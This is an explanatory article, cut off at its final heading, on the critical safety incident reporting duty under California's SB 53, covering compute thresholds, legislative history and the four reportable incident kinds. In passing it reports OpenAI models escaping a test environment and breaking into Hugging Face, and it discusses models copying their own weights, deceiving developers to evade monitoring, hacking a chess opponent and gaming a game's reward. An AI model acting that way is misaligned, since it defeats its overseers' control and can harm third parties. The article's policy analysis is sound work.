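# Critical safety incident reporting to Cal OES under California's SB 53

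## What is the reporting duty, and which companies have it?

Since 1 January 2026, developers of the largest AI models have had to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of those models to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, within 24 hours.

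The reporting duty is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe.

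Much of the rest of SB 53 concerns what developers must publish. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. All developers covered by the act must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The largest must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Under the act's whistleblower protections, developers may not silence or punish certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to the responsible people inside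 the company.

*At the Frontier*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Cal OES as California's public safety and emergency management agency. The agency is not a specialist AI regulator. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially.

### The definitions

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A chess engine does not meet the definition, regardless of how much computing power was used to develop it.

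A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to do that many, and a cluster of 25,000 such chips would need a little under four months.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The act therefore covers a laboratory from the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model. The definition applies regardless of the developer's revenue or where it is based.

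SB 53 does not settle whether a model still in training counts as a frontier model. Its definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If something goes wrong with a half-finished model that has so far used 6 × 10^25, the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet. Cal OES could reply that the definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that a model in training already counts. The question matters because developers use and test unfinished models.

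A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the people and companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. A small frontier developer therefore counts as large if its corporate group's revenues exceed $500 million. The revenues of a minority investor that doesn't control the developer are not included. Because the test uses the previous year's revenues, a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large only in 2027.

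These definitions all concern model developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier, failed California bill that would also have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors. Under SB 53, an airline that runs its bookings on another company's model has no duty to report, and neither does a company whose systems a model breaks into, though either could use the public channel.

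### How to count the operations

Companies build a model in stages. The longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. SB 53 adds together the computing power used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

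The total can therefore rise with further training. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10^25, so it is not a frontier model. If its developer resumes training six months later, uses another 2 × 10^25 operations and releases a new version, that version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. The old version is still not one, even if it is still on sale.

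The wording is less clear for a company that adapts another developer's model. Suppose one developer releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for anyone to download, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The result appears to be a frontier model, since the original run counts toward the threshold. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet that threshold, and the second company has used only a thousandth of it, so on the more natural reading it has no duty to report.

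### Every frontier developer must report, not only the large ones

SB 53 requires all frontier developers, not only large ones, to report critical safety incidents. The operative sentence begins "a frontier developer shall report", without the word "large". A committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) likewise describes the duty as applying to "any frontier model developer", and a legal alert in the National Law Review also describes the duty correctly. The law's heaviest duties, publishing a framework and sending regular summaries to Cal OES, apply only to large frontier developers, and the bill's title refers to "large developers". The technology site Maginative, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, said the law "only applies to the big players", meaning companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which is incorrect for incident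 reports.

Three invented companies show how the tests combine.

Company A took in $8 billion last year and has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer, so it must report critical safety incidents and meet all the other duties.

Company B took in $30 million last year but has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report incidents on the same terms and deadlines as Company A. It must also publish a transparency report, though only what the California State Assembly analysis calls a "high-level" one, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to produce a framework or a quarterly summary. Such companies are probably rare. At the chip speed used above, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or some $140 million at an assumed rent of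 $2 an hour. A start-up with few customers could still pay that with investors' money.

Company C had revenue of $10 billion last year. Its best model matches Company A's on every test but took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and the company has never begun a larger training run. Company C therefore has no frontier model, is not a frontier developer, and has no duty to report. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold but does not require it.

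### The threshold against the models of late 2026

Company C must have seemed unusual when the Legislature passed SB 53. The act's findings describe a need to track the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose a catastrophic risk and require more legislation. They do not address a leading laboratory that reaches the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

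Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, according to a company disclosure reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and that others were well below that frontier, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

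According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. That brings it close to the statutory count, because SB 53 includes those later stages as well. But if a new Claude model starts from an older one, SB 53 appears to count the older model's operations too, and it is not clear that Anthropic did the same.

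Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model. A commenter under that post, Vladimir_Nesov, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models are above the line, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are likely below it. The arithmetic behind such guesses is simple. Pretraining takes about six operations for each parameter (a learned number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is 450 billion parameters in use for any one token, and 60 tokens of text per parameter, or 2.7 × 10^13 tokens in all:

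6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the same models, which is about four times as many and above the threshold. Both figures are one person's estimates, and they are useful mainly for showing how far off a well-informed outsider can be.

### What follows for the duty, and what does not

Anthropic may still be subject to SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it has even one frontier model, or one training run meant to produce one. If only "most" Claude models are below the threshold, some are not. Nothing in the definition ends a company's status as a frontier developer when its later models are smaller.

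A frontier developer must report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Reporting is voluntary for its other models, as it is for Company C. The definition of a critical safety incident leads to the same result, since each of the four kinds involves a frontier model. Two Claude models could do the same thing and cause the same harm, and Anthropic would have to report only the incident involving the model trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

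SB 53 does not define when an incident "pertains to" a model, which is harder to decide when several models are involved. Developers increasingly run models together, with a strong one directing cheaper ones. If a cheaper model does damage while following the strong model's instructions, the incident surely "pertains to" the strong model. That reading seems strained if the strong model only wrote the cheaper model's training data.

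Anthropic's disclosure also does not show where other companies' models stand. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recently put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That would place them far above the 10^26 threshold, but Sacks spoke four days before Anthropic showed that the figure was too high for most of its own 2026 models. McCandlish suggested the opposite, saying that reliance on the threshold had kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI models that had left a test environment broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. McCandlish's remark is weak evidence about the size of OpenAI's models, however, because McCandlish also says in the same 凤凰网 report that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training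 data, and believes that it trains more efficiently than they do.

### Which companies regard themselves as covered

There is no official list of frontier developers. SB 53 does not require them to register, and Cal OES names none on its page about the act. Maginative took the targets to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which is a sensible guess based on size and revenue. A published safety framework is weak evidence that a company is covered, because the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law required it.

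Anthropic has come closest to saying publicly whether it has the duty. McCandlish said that a lower threshold would probably bring *more* Claude models under regulation, which implies that the company already counts some of them as covered. Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models.

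SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in the AGORA database of AI laws, includes the criteria the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

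Computing power does well on the first two, since a developer plans a run before paying for it, but it is hard to verify while laboratories keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish wants rules to take account of what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders can test a released model's abilities, but nobody knows them for certain before training, so a pure capability test would leave developers unsure whether they were covered until late in the process. Coverage was still an open question in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) listed which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

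## Why did California create the duty, and how did its wording change before it passed?

SB 53 was California legislators' second attempt to make AI developers report incidents to the state. The first was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened.

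Four kinds of event counted, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, leak, malicious use or escape of the model weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls on a model
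- unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm, or to help cause it

SB 1047 would have required developers to report some incidents before anyone was hurt. If a thief had copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the developer would probably have had to report the theft within three days. In 2026, people disputed whether the bill would also have covered the Hugging Face incident.

Incident reporting was a small part of SB 1047, which also required safety protocols, a shutdown capability and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes in its July analysis of SB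 53, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. None of these objections concerned incident reporting, which is one way to collect the kind of evidence he found lacking.

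### The working group's case for reporting

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), has a chapter on "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting reports of things that went wrong.

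The main argument for reporting is that regulators can't foresee every way a new technology might do harm. If companies report dangerous events as they occur, regulators can learn about risks they didn't foresee. Pooled reports can also reveal weaknesses shared by several companies' systems. The group expected the burden to be fairly low, because companies have to report only when something goes wrong, and the state can require less paperwork for minor incidents than for severe ones.

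The group drew on existing American reporting systems. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, and federal agencies also take reports of vehicle defects, reactions to vaccines, and cyberattacks. There is evidence that few people report vaccine reactions even when they are required to, so the group suggested legal protection or other incentives for those who report. It put the cost of running the federal cyber-incident scheme for ten years in the billions of dollars, though it thought the benefits were probably much larger. It also warned that some past systems had required so much reporting that useful reports got lost among trivial ones.

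The group therefore advised starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and widening the criteria as reports came in. California had already done something similar with its data breach law, which the Legislature has amended several times to cover more kinds of information. The group suggested that lawmakers consider letting the responsible agency widen the criteria itself. It favoured mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users.

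Supporters of a broad duty and of a narrow one could both cite this advice, because it doesn't settle whether harm must have happened before an event is reportable. A tightly defined set of harms suggests that it must. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also says that systems may define reportable events by "other unintended/detrimental outcomes", and it mentions that monitoring in other fields reveals near misses.

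### From July to September 2025

The version of SB 53 that the Senate passed 37–0 in May 2025 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and had no reporting duty. Wiener added the duty on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's report. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill with amendments that Wiener had accepted. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *California SB 53*, lists three more Assembly versions, dated 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The 5 September version went to the final votes.

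| Provision | 8 July | Committee amendments, 16 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, if annual revenue exceeds $100 million | All frontier developers, whatever their revenue |
| Access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Reportable if unauthorised | No change | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or $1 billion | More than 50, or $1 billion, with a narrower list of causes |
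| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | If it causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test | Reportable | No change | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
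| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days, plus 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | No change |
| Annual anonymised summary | None | From 2027, by the Attorney General | From 2027, by Cal OES |

### The July amendments mostly widened the duty

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that then gave developers 72 hours to report. It asked whether 15 days was fast enough, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency. It kept the 15-day deadline and added the 24-hour alert. For example, a developer that found its model had helped someone make a bioweapon would have to alert the police within 24 hours and send the Attorney General a full report within 15 days.

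Under the 8 July text, only the Attorney General would have seen the reports. The committee feared that other decision-makers would miss serious risks, and this concern led to the annual summary. The amendments also let the Attorney General pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and state agencies. They exempted the reports from California's public records law, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

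The bill came closest to early warning when it added a fifth kind of incident, a model reaching a danger threshold for the first time. If a developer decided, for instance, that a model had crossed such a threshold because it could give expert-level help with biological weapons, the developer would have had to tell the state, even if nothing had gone wrong and nobody had misused the model.

Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 also widened the duty to cover smaller disasters. The San Francisco Public Press dates this change to 5 September, but it already appears in the committee's marked-up text of 16 July. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had challenged Wiener on the original figure at a hearing, saying, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the newspaper, "We had to pick a number," which suggests that neither figure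 had much analysis behind it.

### When death or injury became a condition

Two of the four original kinds of incident required harm. A catastrophic risk had to have materialised, and a loss of control had to have hurt someone or caused a loss of money or property. The September text removed loss of money or property from the loss-of-control clause, so it no longer covers a model that escapes its developer's control and wipes a company's records but injures nobody.

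Both July versions of the bill made any unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights reportable. The San Francisco Public Press traces the words requiring death or injury to the amendment of 5 September, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) includes them in its analysis of that version. By then, the deception clause had also gained its extra condition, which requires increased risk but not injury, and the danger-threshold clause had been removed.

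Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights matter before anyone is hurt because whoever has full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag" and said it leads to the injuries. The September wording seems weakest to me here, because the developer has no duty to report a theft during the period when the state could do most about it.

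The final September text was narrower in some respects, but it extended the duty to every frontier developer. The July amendments had limited the duty to companies with more than $100 million in revenue. The September text also let developers amend a report when they learn more.

### Who asked for the changes?

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". One example it gave was limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

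The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the definitions vague and contradictory. They objected that catastrophic risk covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and that it included merely assisting in a cyberattack. They also wanted exclusions for publicly available information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The September text addressed all four points, at least in part. It refers only to a single incident, counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and contains both exclusions. These edits affect reporting because two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the definition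 of catastrophic risk.

The trade groups had less success changing the 15-day deadline. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts by then and asked for flexibility to investigate. The right to amend a report helps with that, but the deadline stayed, and they were still objecting to it in September. They also said that a developer can't report on incidents in systems that other companies have built from its model and now control.

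No opponent asked for a death-or-injury condition on stolen weights in the letters that the committee reproduced, though somebody may have asked for it in private. Wiener was negotiating with technology companies opposed to the bill in late August, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). Encode, another sponsor, said that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Mebust said that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics also took part in the discussions, that Anthropic gave technical assistance, and that Wiener talked with the trade group TechNet.

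The public record does not show who requested the late edits. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office, and its article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that Wiener could not recall the details and a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

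It is also unclear why Cal OES replaced the Attorney General. Cost may have been a reason. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb the cost (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). It may also have mattered that Cal OES already housed the state's cybersecurity coordination centre. Speed is a less convincing explanation, because the committee had the same doubt about both agencies. It wrote in July that law enforcement could respond to an emergency in ways the Attorney General might not be able to, and in September it wrote the same about Cal OES.

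Legislators had little time to examine the amended bill. Because the changes were extensive, it went back to the privacy committee on 11 September, where each side had two witnesses with two minutes each, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters (2025). The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate passed it on 13 September.

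Legislators followed the working group's advice to start with narrow criteria, but not its suggestion that an agency might be allowed to widen them later. Only the Legislature can change the list of reportable incidents. The Department of Technology makes annual recommendations, but they concern which models and developers the act covers. In November 2025, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that there were no plans to update SB 53.

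## What counts as a critical safety incident?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. An event is reportable only if it has every element of at least one of them:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
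- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reading of the act. This has already mattered in the case of the attack on Hugging Face, which the state said did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November the state recommended more incident reporting, according to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

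The California Legislature defined "catastrophic risk", "model weight" and "property", but not "loss of control", "causing" or "materially increased". Cal OES does not explain the undefined terms on its page about the act either, and refers readers to the text of the bill. Developers therefore have to interpret these terms themselves when they decide whether to report.

### Theft of model weights, or tampering with them

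The weights clause covers unauthorised "access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Exfiltration means copying data out of the system that holds it.

Using a model does not count as accessing its weights. The clause therefore does not apply if a criminal steals a customer's password and questions the model through its normal interface, even if the answers cause great harm. It also does not apply if a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, an ordinary download is not unauthorised. The clause does not require a human thief. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server without permission would meet every element except the injury.

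Bodily injury to one person is enough, and the injury can be slight, because the definition of a critical safety incident omits the word "serious", which appears in the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also does not require the injury to happen in California.

It is harder to say when a theft "results in" an injury, because SB 53 has no test for how direct the connection must be and no time limit. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March, trains away its safeguards and sells the copy. In September the buyer uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The buyer would not have had that copy without the theft, but the sale and the attack were separate decisions, and the buyer might have carried out the attack with another model.

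The developer may also never learn of the death. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note that a developer may know someone has taken its weights but often can't see what happens next, because the harm occurs outside its systems. They used ten cases to test a set of rules for escalating AI incidents, and concluded that in most situations where early warning would be useful, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both require a report only once harm is confirmed.

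Gomez and colleagues quote the weights clause as also covering property damage, but that wording comes from the act's whistleblower provisions, which define a critical safety incident separately. The whistleblower definition includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage or loss, and it applies to all foundation models, not only frontier models. It is used to identify the employees the provisions protect, who are those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. If stolen weights lead to a $50 million fraud and no injuries, the theft meets the whistleblower definition, but the developer doesn't have to report it under the weights clause. The act doesn't explain the difference.

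### What a catastrophic risk is

The clause on catastrophic harm is nine words long: "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." Almost everything depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has five parts:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
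4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evade the control of its developer or user.

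Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an incident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 others would pass the casualty threshold. Casualties and dollar damage are not combined, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", which probably covers money in an account and valuable data as well as buildings. A fall in a company's share price does not count, because the act excludes loss of equity value. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and knocked $4 billion off the victim's market value, only the $300 million would count. It is less clear whether sales lost during an outage count. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the threshold as $1 billion in "economic damages", which would include lost sales, but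 the act refers only to property.

**What is a single incident?** Suppose that copies of one model, running unsupervised, steal $3 million from each of 400 companies over a weekend, for a total of $1.2 billion. The state could call this one incident, since the same model did the same thing for the same reason. The developer could call it 400 incidents, each far below the threshold, and point out that legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem for incident reporting generally, because nobody has settled where one AI incident ends and the next begins, or how to count a failure that recurs.

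Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for having no rule for adding up small harms. One of their examples is the non-consensual sexual images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Such a rule would not have made that case reportable, because making these images is not among the kinds of conduct the act lists, and the main harms were distress and loss of dignity rather than serious injury or loss of property.

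The California State Assembly committee that reviewed the bill explained that each type of conduct on the bill's list once required expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one.

The condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks and crimes but not to weapons. A model that answers a terrorist's questions about nerve gas can therefore pose a catastrophic risk even if a human directs every step. If a criminal uses a model to write attack code and approves each action, the attack does not meet the condition, even if it does $3 billion in damage. If the criminal gives the model a target and leaves it to run unsupervised, the attack probably does meet it. The act doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so it is unclear whether an attack would meet the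 condition if the criminal read a progress report every few hours.

The reference to crimes is also unclear, because murder requires a particular state of mind and the Legislature did not explain how to apply that requirement to a model. An honest mistake would presumably not count as murder. If a model controlling chemical dosing at a water plant miscalculated and poisoned 200 people, it would not have helped anyone make a weapon, launched a cyberattack or evaded control, so on the most natural reading the disaster would not come from a "catastrophic risk".

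**The exclusions.** Three kinds of risk do not count.

The act excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". For example, the exclusion covers a model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook. It doesn't cover information whose only other source is a rival's chatbot, because that source can't be a foundation model. The exclusion is harder to apply when every fact is public but the model has assembled them. The committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get detailed protocols in under an hour. A developer could argue that the underlying facts were in published papers. The state could answer that a step-by-step plan is not in a similar form to scattered papers, which fits the committee's reason for covering weapons help.

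The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military used a frontier model in a lawful strike that killed 60 people, the deaths would not count. The exclusion does not cover state agencies, foreign governments or unlawful federal activity.

Finally, the act excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. If a power company's control system fails and kills people, the developer of the model that writes the company's customer emails does not have to report the deaths. This exclusion probably changes little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

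These exclusions limit only the two clauses that depend on catastrophic risk. They don't apply to stolen weights or to loss of control.

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable", but the act does not specify who must be able to foresee it, or when. After a disaster that surprised everyone, a developer could argue that no foreseeable risk had existed, so no catastrophic risk had come about. That would be odd, because the governor's working group recommended reporting largely as a way to learn about dangers that nobody foresaw. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the general type of accident was foreseeable, rather than the exact sequence of events.

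### Does the harm itself have to be catastrophic?

Suppose a model gives a group expert-level help making nerve gas, and the group releases it in a railway station. The gas could have killed hundreds of people, but the ventilation works unusually well, so 12 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt. Has a catastrophic risk materialised?

The case for "no" starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in which a risk materialises when the feared harm happens. Here that harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it did not happen. The California State Assembly committee described catastrophic risks as those that "would result in" harm on that scale. Singer and Phillips-Robins also seem to read the clause this way, since they call the reporting threshold "a high bar" and paraphrase this part of it as "materialized catastrophic harm".

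The argument for counting smaller harms is that the clause requires only "harm". Legislators put numerical thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk and could have repeated them here. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and one of its findings is that prompt reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A reporting duty that began only at the 51st casualty would do little for that purpose, because the state would hardly need a developer to report a disaster of that size, though it might still need the developer to explain that a model was involved.

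The committee's own example of a critical incident gives this side some support. In it, a developer detects that its model had "helped develop a bioweapon". The example mentions no deaths and doesn't fit the clauses on weights, loss of control or deception. But it is weak evidence, because an unused weapon has not necessarily caused any harm, so the example falls outside even the more generous reading. It may be left over from July, when the bill also required developers to report that a model had reached a danger threshold.

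Requiring full-scale harm fits the wording better, and a court would probably adopt that reading. The other reading is not unreasonable and better serves the act's purpose, so a cautious developer would report the railway attack.

Even on the generous reading, a small harm is reportable only if it came from a risk of very large harm. For example, an unsupervised model might launch a cyberattack that does $200 million in damage. If it released self-spreading malware that engineers stopped early, the attack could foreseeably have done more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that deleted the files of one mid-sized company probably could not have done that much, so it would not be reportable on either reading.

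### Loss of control

The loss-of-control clause applies only when losing control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. As with stolen weights, one minor injury is enough.

The central term, "loss of control," has no settled meaning for the Legislature to borrow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that SB 53 uses the term, but found no common, clear definition in AI research or other safety-critical industries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a strict definition from the 2026 AI Safety Report, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

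Applying that definition to SB 53 would exclude many incidents. For example, a model directing warehouse robots might ignore an order to stop, and a robot might break a worker's arm two minutes before staff cut the power. This would not count as a loss of control, because the staff regained control quickly and easily.

Defining loss of control to require a model that nobody can recover seems too narrow for this clause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses that definition to limit its scope to catastrophic and existential dangers, whereas the Legislature set the threshold here at one injury. The definition of catastrophic risk already covers models that evade control and threaten mass casualties, so the loss-of-control clause would add very little if it were read this narrowly.

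The committee's background discussion also suggests a broad reading of the term. Under the heading "loss of control", it described a program that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing into other boats, and a language model that tried to cheat at chess by hacking its opponent. People could easily have switched off either system. These examples don't define the term, however, and a court might give them little weight.

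It is also unclear whose control matters. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of the "frontier developer or user", but the loss-of-control clause mentions neither. If a customer's model stops obeying the customer, as in the warehouse example, the clause probably applies even though the developer's own systems are working normally.

When a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the developer loses some control over the model, but the user has the control he or she wants. If this counted as loss of control, a developer would have to report every injury that resulted from such a trick. The Legislature probably did not intend that, because it dealt with misuse elsewhere, where it covered only expert-level help with weapons capable of mass harm.

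Ordinary errors are probably outside the clause too. Suppose a chatbot answers a patient's question about a medicine with the wrong dose, and the patient dies as a result. Nobody tried and failed to stop or redirect the model, so the developer has no duty to report the death unless "loss of control" means any behaviour that the developer did not want.

The clause requires a loss of control "causing" injury, while the weights clause uses "results in" and the definition of catastrophic risk uses "materially contribute". Lawyers often assume that different words in the same act have different meanings, so "causing" may require a closer connection than "materially contribute". In the warehouse, the connection is obvious, but it would be less so if the model had shut down a lift and a worker had then fallen on the stairs.

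Harm that builds up gradually is particularly hard to fit into these clauses. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Even if the chatbot contributed to some of these cases, they would usually involve no stolen weights, loss of control or single incident. Psychological harm probably doesn't count as "bodily injury" either.

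### A model that deceives its developer

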